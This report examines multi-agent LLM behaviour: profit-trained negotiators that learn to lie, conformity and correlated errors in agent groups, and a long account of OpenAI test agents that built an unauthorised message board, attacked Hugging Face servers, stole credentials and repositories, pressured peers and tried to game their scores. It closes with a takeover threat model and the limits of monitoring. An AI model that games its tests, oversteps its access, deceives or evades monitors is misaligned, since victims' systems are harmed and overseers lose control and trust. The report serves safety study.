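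Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit, without rewarding it for lying. When they trained only the buyer, the average price fell by 45% of the gap between the two sides' limits, and the buyer's honesty fell by 0.35. When they trained only the seller, the price rose by 35% or 47% of the gap, depending on the training method, and honesty fell by as much as 0.72. With one of the methods, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

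When a single model learned to play both buyer and seller by negotiating against itself, prices mostly moved towards the seller instead of settling at a fair level. Training also raised the share of negotiations that failed by up to 14 percentage points. Offers became more extreme, although the messages stayed bland.

Training on profit alone taught the buyer and the seller to exploit their partners. They earned more for their owners by making false claims, but with unfamiliar partners they gave up deals that other models would have closed. This result depends on the rules of the bargaining. In a second-price auction, where the honest bid is also the most profitable, the same kind of training should make agents more honest.

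### From two agents to hundreds

None of these studies comes close to the groups of hundreds that other developers run.

| Study | What learned | Partners in a negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | A pair of agents, or one agent and a community of ten | 1 |
| Piche and colleagues | One model playing both sides | 1 |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | One model, in one role or both | 1 |
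| Liu and colleagues, buyer | One buyer | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues, seller | One seller | 3, and 5 in the second test |

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also used a single fixed opponent. No public study appears to have trained hundreds of language-model agents to bargain with each other.

One obstacle is the amount of computation required. Piche and colleagues took about 48 hours to train a model for Trust-and-Split on one H100, a high-end AI chip. At that rate, training each of the 124,750 pairs in a group of 500 separately would take about 6 million chip-hours, or nearly 700 years on one chip. A developer could instead let pairs meet at random, but even one game per pair would fill 1,949 training batches of 64 games, and the agents would keep changing between meetings. Training one model to play all 500 parts would take far less computation,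 but the agents would then learn to deal with copies of themselves rather than with agents from 500 different owners.

The opponent-aware update also becomes harder to apply with many agents. An agent with only one partner can attribute a bad round to that partner and retaliate without affecting anyone else. If 500 agents share a resource, one agent's overuse barely changes anyone's score, and an agent that retaliates by taking more hurts the cooperative agents as well as the one overusing the resource.

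*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) provides the closest evidence at this scale. The study used three current models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in three social dilemmas about shared costs and resources. It simulated cultural evolution, in which successful strategies spread, and did not train the models' weights. In all three games, selfish strategies came to dominate larger groups, and everyone scored low. In groups of four, selection between whole groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games.

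## Whether agreement in a large group means the answer is right

How far a developer should trust an answer that most of their hundreds of agents give, when no program can check it, depends on why the agents agree. They may have found separate evidence for it, but they may also have copied each other or made the same mistake because they run on the same model.

### A choice with no right answer

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia isolated the effect of copying by giving agents a choice between two meaningless letters. Half of each group started with one letter and half with the other. At each step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it every other agent's current letter and asked which letter it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps, no reward and no instruction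 to agree with the others. The researchers also swapped the letters at random so that a model's slight preference for one couldn't decide the outcome.

In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Nine of the ten models followed the same formula. Let *m* be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. The probability that the next agent chooses the first option is then

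*P*(*m*) = ½ · [1 + tanh(β · *m*)]

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force, because it measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so *m* = 0.2. With β = 1.5, tanh(0.3) is about 0.29, and the next agent chooses the first option with a probability of 64.6%. This is more than the 60% who support it now, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.8, which is below the dividing line of β = 1, the probability is 57.9%, so the majority tends to shrink towards an even split.

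A growing majority doesn't always become unanimous. At β = 1.5, it levels off at about 93% of the group, and the remaining agents have to join by chance. That happens quickly in a group of five but practically never in a group of 500. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that a group of *N* agents reaches unanimity quickly only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows. Each model therefore has a group size beyond which full agreement becomes very unlikely.

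| Model | Largest group that reliably agrees |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest size tested |

These model versions all date from 2024, and more capable models generally had higher limits, so current models may well agree in larger groups. The figure for GPT-4 Turbo is rough because the researchers timed only one run with 1,000 agents. The limits may also be specific to this choice. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) tested groups with a different game, in which agents have to settle on a common name. According to the senior author's university, City St George's, the group size at which behaviour changed depended on the model and on what the agents were deciding.

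De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model followed the same law, but the preprint excludes GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities. In an interview with Dolan for *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), he calls majority-following a basic ingredient of coordination but says it does not show whether agents can divide up work.

The experiment gives developers reason to be cautious about relying on agreement. A thousand agents can agree unanimously on something none of them has evidence for, because a few early choices happened to push the group toward it.

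### Following a majority that is wrong

Dolan also describes two follow-up preprints from the same group, neither peer-reviewed. In the first, models looked at simple images and had to say, for example, which of two lines was as long as a third. They were always right when they answered alone. When the prompt stated that other participants had chosen the wrong line, the models began to choose it too. They chose it more often if the prompt described the others as scientists or judges than if it described them as children or chatbots.

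The second, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), applied the method to 100 pairs of opposing positions on subjects such as environmental policy, where the models did have preferences of their own. Groups of 50 often settled for a long time on a position that their members tended to reject individually, because an early majority had formed around it. A few agents programmed never to change their position could also bring the whole group to that position, and the others kept it after the researchers removed those agents.

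It may help to record each agent's answer before it sees anyone else's. If 90 of 100 agents agree at the end but only 20 gave that answer at the start, most of the agreement came from the discussion. The answer may still be right, since one agent may have found the decisive fact and told the others, but someone then has to check that fact.

### The Flag Game

The Flag Game does have a right answer, and each agent holds a different piece of the evidence for it. In *Flag Game*, a study from Harvard University and NTT Research, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) had agents identify a national flag. The software chose one of 28 countries and gave each agent a rectangle covering one-sixteenth of that country's flag. In the main experiment, agents running on GPT-4o talked in pairs. One agent named a country and gave a one-sentence reason, and the other added the message to its memory, which held eight messages.

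The flags of France and Peru both have a white stripe in the middle and a red one on the right, so an agent that sees only a small red and white rectangle of the French flag may reasonably say Peru. In one series with the French flag, a group of four agents lacked decisive evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru.

The average share of agents that ended with the right country was highest in groups of 16. The table shows how the runs ended. It gives ranges because Pavlova and Tanaka varied how large a majority counts as agreement, from 75% to 100%, and how large a minority counts as a camp. In the remaining runs, the agents ended scattered over several countries.

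| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split into camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 8 | 47% | 5–24% | 26–45% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 32 | 42–47% | 0% | 32–55% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

With only about 40 runs per group size, the drop in correct agreement between 16 and 128 agents amounts to about five runs, which could be chance. The shift from wrong agreement to split groups is much too large to be chance.

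Pavlova and Tanaka conclude that agreement under social pressure may be more of a concern than disagreement. In their data, though, agreement was less common in larger groups but more reliable. When four agents agreed, they were wrong more than a third of the time, but when 128 agreed, they were never wrong. This is probably because 128 agents saw far more of the flag than four did, so it wouldn't hold for 128 agents that had all read the same document.

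The researchers explain the camps by dividing the rectangles into three kinds. Some clearly indicate the true country, some point to a rival, and the rest are ambiguous. Agents with clear evidence mostly stick to their answer, and agents with ambiguous evidence copy others. In one of the cases the researchers calculate, about 29% of rectangles point to the truth and 16% to the rival. A group of four then has a 25% chance of containing no agent with clear evidence for the truth, in which case it can easily drift into a wrong answer. With 16 agents, that chance drops to 0.4%, but the chance that at least one agent has misleading evidence rises from 50% to 94%. Agents with clear evidence for different countries can't convert each other, and each side keeps persuading some of the undecided. This explains the split well, but the peak in accuracy less well. The peak appears in the model only when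 the researchers feed in the evidence measured in each run, and then it comes at 32 agents, not 16.

Pavlova and Tanaka also tested ways to improve the result:

- **Telling agents how much to trust each other:** In groups of eight where every agent saw all the guesses, the share with the right answer rose from 0.54 to 0.81 as the prompt put more weight on other agents' guesses. When 16 agents talked in pairs, the strongest version of this advice did worse than a milder one, because it helped wrong answers spread.
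- **Mixing models:** Teams that combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model alone. The two were about equally accurate, but GPT-4o's wrong answers usually fitted what it had seen, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country that didn't fit.
- **Choosing a different manager:** A manager that saw only the reports, not the flag, was right 57% of the time when it ran on GPT-5.4 and about 48% when it ran on GPT-4o.
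- **Adding good evidence:** With the German flag, the researchers gave an eighth of the agents a rectangle that clearly identified the country. This raised accuracy by 40 percentage points in groups of eight, but by only about 17 points in groups of 128.

The last result suggests that informing a few members of a large group may not be enough to correct it. Models also differ in how firmly they hold on to good evidence. In a separate test, as messages naming another country accumulated, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up an answer that its own rectangle clearly supported, while GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept theirs.

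### Why 100 copies are not 100 opinions

Agents can agree on a wrong answer without exchanging messages. The usual argument for majority voting depends on agents making their mistakes independently. For example, if 101 agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose the agents are copies of one model with the same blind spots. On three-quarters of the questions, each copy has a 75% chance of being right. The other quarter contain a trap, and each copy has only a 15% chance of getting them right. A single copy is still right 60% of the time (0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 15%), but the majority is almost certain to be wrong on the trap questions.

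| Agents voting | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 72% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 75% |

In the right-hand column, adding agents beyond the first hundred brings no improvement. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that, as a group grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right.

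Researchers often express the loss as an effective number of voters. If ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors, then

effective voters = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) · ρ)

In the example, ρ is about 0.28, so the vote of 101 agents varies as much as that of 3.5 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, the vote of a thousand agents varies as much as that of about ten independent ones. The formula describes how much the vote varies from question to question, so two groups with the same effective number can still differ in accuracy.

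Measured correlations between agents' answers are high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine LLM judges had the effect of 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, that would be expected on fewer than one. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to stand in for individual voters and ran each model five times. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%, so taking the majority of five runs was no more accurate than using one.

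Varying the instructions is the easiest remedy, but it did not improve voting results in the only test of it in this report. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave copies of a model different strategies for competition mathematics, such as trying small cases first or working backwards.

Mixing models worked in the Flag Game, but adding more of them can make a vote worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between models that are individually accurate. Combining the best available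 models may therefore provide less variety than expected, even when they come from different companies.

An outside check has more potential. At least one of the 15 models correctly answered 98.4% of the questions on Colombian law, so a checker that always recognised the right answer would raise the group's score from 84.3% to 98.4%. No real checker is perfect, so this is an upper limit, but it shows that the group often chose a wrong answer when one of its members had the right one. The check has to be independent of the group. A statute or a program that runs the code qualifies, but a second copy of the same model adds little, particularly if the two agents approve each other's work. Where no independent check exists, a judge can at least read the arguments. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that auditing the agents' reasoning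 works better than counting their answers.

A developer can also change how many votes it takes to decide. If missing a dangerous case does much more harm than a false alarm, three alarms out of nine may be enough. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models on four screening tasks. Choosing the threshold based on how harmful each kind of error was and how the models' errors were correlated reduced losses by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. A threshold that accounted for the harm but ignored the correlations reduced losses by about 13%.

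### What goes wrong in recorded runs

Experiments with flags and multiple-choice questions isolate one kind of failure at a time. Cemri and colleagues (2025) instead read transcripts of agents at work and sorted the failures into 14 kinds in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from their analysis of more than 200 transcripts from seven systems. The table includes examples of the kinds of failure in each category.

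| Category | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | Ignoring the task's instructions, repeating finished steps, losing track of the conversation | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking when something is unclear, withholding information, ignoring another agent's message | 36.9% |
| Checking the result | Stopping too early, not checking, approving a wrong result | 21.3% |

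*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a finer breakdown under the same scheme, in which the failures people might expect in a group were among the rarest. Withholding information accounted for 0.8% of failures and ignoring another agent for 1.9%. Repeating a finished step, which a single agent can also do, accounted for 15.7%. These figures suggest that many failures in groups are mistakes by individual agents.

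The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the researchers tried different orchestration and clearer role definitions, the obvious remedy for the largest category, but found that these measures alone were not enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their view that better models won't be enough either, because even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organisation. The paper itself proposes having several agents do each step and accepting the result they agree on. This can remove random errors, but not errors that all the agents share.

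The systems in the transcripts, such as AutoGen and ChatDev, typically ran a handful of agents on models that are now old, so the shares may be different for hundreds of current agents. A newer classification, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, which it acknowledges is a limitation. If agents in successful discussions withhold information just as often, withholding it may not have caused the failures.

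In case studies from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups of agents estimated probabilities under different protocols. In one case, agents criticised each other's estimates until the minority gave up a correct view. In another, agents worked one after the other, and the later ones turned weak evidence into a confident estimate because none of them checked the first agent's findings. The same error could occur in Dochkina's Sequential protocol, in which every agent builds on earlier work. Her judge scored the finished text and might have missed such an error.

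### Fifty agents in Minecraft

A group can also spend time reaching agreement it doesn't need. In a trial by Y Combinator and Olam Labs, 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol had three hours to build a thriving civilisation in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build with them. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, zombies killed many of the agents on the first night, and the group then abandoned many of its ambitious plans to concentrate on surviving. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to apply one piece of bone meal to one block of wheat.

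The zombies may have contributed more to the failure than the bureaucracy that Tom's Hardware blames. The fertiliser discussion took 44 of the group's 9,000 agent-minutes, or about 0.5%. The trial was also a single run without a comparison group. The researchers say they had seen similar behaviour in coding agents, so it isn't unique to the game.

In a separate contest between two teams of ten, a software fault stopped the agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed the fault and shared workarounds, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. An agent that tested this in a different way could have corrected them, but another agent reaching the same conclusion would only have made it look more certain.

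The researchers didn't test a remedy for the endless discussions. The makers of Project Sid, an earlier Minecraft trial with 1,000 agents, had to add external mechanisms to break the cycles their agents fell into, according to BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*.

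## When hundreds of agents organised against their instructions

People set up the groups described so far to work together. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI organised themselves, although the company meant each of them to work alone. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specific weakness. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test from 7 July, each with its own task.

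The agents got out of isolation and tried to make their scores misleading. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

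*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the group worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety research nonprofits. OpenAI let them examine the agents' messages and written reasoning.

### How newcomers learned of the effort

The group started with one agent, which concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas where agents with other tasks could read it. Other agents came across the messages, without being sent there, while looking for a way out of their own tasks, many of which were also impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

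Newcomers caught up by reading earlier messages and asking questions. About ten hours after the first message, an agent appeared with the same task as the founder and a much larger compute budget. It asked for the founder's notes, and the founder sent a file of findings and unfinished projects so the newcomer could take over the research. Handovers like this let a project continue after the agents that began it had stopped.

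The messages were strings of abbreviations and code names, yet agents often understood them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that copies of one model working on similar tasks share enough context to infer what the messages left out. Newcomers often joined an existing line of work without considering whether it would help with their own task. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in it, though some may have done so only briefly.

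### How the agents divided the work

The agent that took over the founder's notes became the main coordinator. It noticed that many agents were duplicating each other's work and sent hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

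New coordinators appeared as the work changed. On the afternoon of 11 July, one agent ran code inside Hugging Face's systems and soon began directing others, which specialised in separate "lanes" of the attack. The other agents needed what the two coordinators had: the earlier one held the founder's notes and a large budget, and the later one had access to Hugging Face's systems. Neither had formal authority, so an assignment worked only if another agent accepted it.

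Wijk and colleagues sorted what the agents posted between 7 and 13 July:

| Kind of entry | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 50% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 26% |
| Results | 6,716 | 9% |
| Files | 5,161 | 7% |
| Coordination, such as claiming a task or asking others to wait | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

On these figures, agents mostly used the board to share and request information. The true share of coordination is probably higher, because the software sorted messages largely by how they began, and at least one of the main coordinator's assignments begins like a reply. The table also leaves out about 75,000 entries that the software couldn't classify, most of which were probably fragments of files.

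The agents made rules as they went along. An agent could claim ownership of a shared file, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody vetoed the plan. The owner later thanked it. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when none replied. Some agents also overwrote shared work despite requests to wait, much like the self-organising programmers in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment.

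Some conventions spread by imitation. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently independently, because the main board had become too crowded. Others copied the second agent's mailbox, and one later mailbox received more than 100 entries. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing important messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. At least 19 adopted the method that day.

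The investigators couldn't determine how much of this coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. But by 13 July the group hadn't found what it was looking for, a general way to pass impossible tasks.

### Persuading agents to give up their runs

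Some of the group's experiments could crash the agent that ran them or end its run. The other agents would learn from the result, but that agent would probably fail its own task. The main coordinator often assigned a long-running agent to find agents with little budget left and ask them to volunteer.

Recruiters could apply considerable pressure. One agent had promised to run such an experiment but tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told it that it had already spoiled its own chance of passing, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should "please honor commit". The reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness to the group and decided to go ahead, though Wijk and colleagues aren't certain it ran the experiment. In a different experiment, the volunteer was allowed to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath".

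Many of these agents didn't think they were giving up much. One still had a very large budget but agreed after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another agent, which still expected to pass, had proposed one of the riskier kinds of experiment. It cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing its task because it judged the risk of failing too high.

Agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any trying to leave the common work to others. Piche and colleagues found that ordinary training makes models greedy, but their models competed for a limited number of points, whereas an ExploitGym agent lost nothing when another one passed. For most agents, helping used only some of their budget.

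### What the agents that declined said

Few agents refused to take part on ethical grounds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that noted others had broken into Hugging Face's servers and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" and decided not to join. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that recognised another's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay away.

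Other agents objected to particular actions but continued with the rest. One had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to, on ethical grounds, but kept using stolen credentials. Another suggested emailing the owner of a private data set to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. A third vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the agent that had suggested it dropped the idea.

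Most agents that recognised the attack as out of bounds took part anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it took the post as authorisation. These agents may have been following the majority, as the models in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment did, but they also had their own reasons to join.

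Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some of them decided it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. Some agents raised their concerns on the message board instead.

### What the agents were after

The investigators had a language model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and list each agent's reasons for joining. An agent could have more than one.

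| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

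Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, and that stealing answers mattered less to them. The model labelled understanding the scoring as the main aim for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main aim for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they think the two aims are hard to separate.

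If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they hoped to find something that would help them pass the test. Only a quarter cited an assignment or a division of labour. The attack couldn't have helped them pass, because the check they were trying to satisfy was not part of OpenAI's version of the test.

### Explanations for the behaviour

OpenAI attributes the unauthorised communication to its multi-agent training, and believes the habit of collaborating carried over to situations where agents had no messaging tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool left notes for each other in shared systems, and the training reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, increased sharply.

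These figures show that the behaviour got worse during training, but not that multi-agent training started it. The model had also trained while agents had an unauthorised message board, so it may have learned directly that such boards are useful. OpenAI could separate the two causes by training a similar model without multi-agent tasks or access to a board, but it hasn't reported such a test.

Pursuit of the score better explains which agents joined. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to take part. But an agent interested only in its own score had little reason to help others with different tasks, so pursuit of the score can't explain all of the cooperation.

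The agents probably cooperated faster because they thought alike. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be why they understood each other so quickly and why two of them invented mailboxes separately. But most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never used the board, even though many were presumably copies of the same model, so an agent also needed a reason to look for help.

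The evidence best fits a combination of these causes. Impossible tasks and training for high scores led agents to look for a way round the test, and training to collaborate probably made them more willing to work with the agents they found. The published evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

Accounts also differ on how unusual the incident was. In its technical report, OpenAI calls it "an outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led other agents away from their goals. The size of the July group may have been exceptional, but agents had been leaving each other unauthorised notes since May. OpenAI erased the first board in early July and restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents were communicating again within a day. OpenAI's researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models had a general tendency to set up such boards.

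### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and OpenAI decided which period they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The investigators give it as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. They didn't examine the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which went on until 19 July.

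The agreed questions also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The dispute over causes therefore relies mainly on evidence that OpenAI collected about itself.

The investigators couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They write that the report discloses any removals that were important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they were aware of this when they decided on wording and redactions.

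By the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which contained roughly 30% of the agent activity in the attack. By the end, they had about 1,300, which covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents for most of the analysis. These agents made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one described a deceptive change that an agent had submitted to Hugging Face but did not make clear that the change was malicious.

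GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which it lied to them, but they can't rule out that it did, and they warn that it may have made the group seem better coordinated than it was. The message counts and quoted exchanges are more reliable than the agents' reasons for joining, because the model labelled those reasons and its labels weren't checked.

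### OpenAI's account and later measures

OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded to some of the signs earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to agents using such a board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response didn't realise what the messages meant.

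OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the main model's weights, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and began to isolate its test systems more strictly. It now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

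OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and then asking for help or stopping. This addresses the circumstances that led agents to the board. It is also building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This may be harder, because models that became too suspicious would be worse at working in authorised groups, where they have to accept instructions from other agents.

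According to OpenAI, adding the software and instructions from its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during ExploitGym. If so, the July tests are a poor guide to how often its products would behave this way. But the company calls the experiments behind this figure preliminary, and it designed them after the incident.

### A warning about future groups

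Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, considers the incident a major warning and possibly the last clear one. Before the investigation, she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, or perhaps one agent with several sub-agents. She thinks the incident is more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a takeover by AI agents, which she expects would begin inside an AI company.

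She expects leading agents will probably be able, within six months, to keep a hidden group running inside such a company. That group could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more work to agents, the group could gain control over the development of later models, and eventually over systems that governments and armies depend on.

The handovers and the number of agents involved support part of this argument, because they show that agents can continue a project beyond any single run. The later steps are more speculative. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. The main coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack once it found nothing relevant to its own goals. Cotra acknowledges that the agents made little effort to hide, but she worries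 that later groups might, which would leave investigators with less evidence. Her estimate of "halfway" is a personal judgement, since nobody has a scale for measuring it.

### Whether "swarm" is the right word

Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains people in cybersecurity, told CBS News that a swarm divides work and leaves notes for the next agent. His description fits what the agents did without assuming that they shared a mind. The word "swarm" can also suggest that the agents had a common will. David Krueger, who founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, compared such groups to bees in an interview with CBS and said that a hive might be "better viewed as having one single mind".

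The records contain many signs that the agents made their own decisions. Agents ignored requests to pause, bargained over who would take a risk, vetoed each other's plans and sometimes refused to take part. OpenAI writes that the group was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". The agents called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", and one volunteer reasoned that "We should obey collective", so the idea of belonging to a group influenced some of their choices. But most of the agents whose reasons the investigators classified were looking for information that might help them pass the test.

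The objection to the word is therefore mostly right about the agents' motives. It is a weaker reason to treat the incident as a narrow failure, because hundreds of agents, each trying to pass a test, still worked together to break into another company's systems.

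## Whether people can supervise groups of this size

The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million messages in about 88 hours, or roughly 8.5 a second. At ten seconds a message, about 85 people would have had to read continuously to keep up. OpenAI writes that it maintained strict safeguards throughout, "including monitoring and isolation", but doesn't explain in its announcement how the monitoring worked.

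Most groups send far fewer messages. Agents that built a chatbot over nine days sent about 175,000 messages, according to a report of 25 November 2026 by Patiño, Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face. The 50 agents in the Minecraft trial sent about 5,900 in three hours, according to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*. The table compares these groups with the message board of July 2026, whose count includes files.

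| Group | Duration | Messages | Messages per minute | Readers needed, at ten seconds a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July message board | About 5 days | Over 70,000 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Hugging Face's chatbot | 9 days | About 175,000 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Minecraft | 3 hours | About 5,900 | 33 | 5.5 |
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours | 2.7 million | 511 | 85 |

On these figures, two people on duty at all times could have read the July board as it filled up. The workload may have been larger. La Nación's *Será difícil orientar a la IA si no entendemos cómo “piensa”* reports more than a million entries on the board, perhaps because it counts fragments of files separately.

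Messages are also only a small part of what agents write. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 3,000 working years to get through all 130 billion tokens from the Navier–Stokes agents. Supervisors therefore have to read a sample, rely on summaries or let models read for them.

### What each shortcut loses

A random sample works well for detecting anything common. In the July group, nine of 30 sampled agents had work from the main coordinator. That was enough to show that the coordinator's influence was wide, although the true share of agents with its work could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

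Random sampling works badly for rare events. Suppose that 100 of the 2.7 million messages reveal a plan to break a rule. Someone who reads 1,000 messages at random has about a 4% chance of seeing any of them, and would have to read about 81,000 for a 95% chance. A single message may also make no sense without the exchange around it. Sampling whole conversations solves that problem, but the supervisor can then read fewer samples in the same time.

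A summary can cover the whole run, but it leaves out whatever its writer considers unimportant. OpenAI's Codex summaries of useful ideas suited researchers who wanted a proof. A supervisor may care more about an unanswered objection or an attempt to reach a forbidden server, which the writer of such a summary has no reason to mention.

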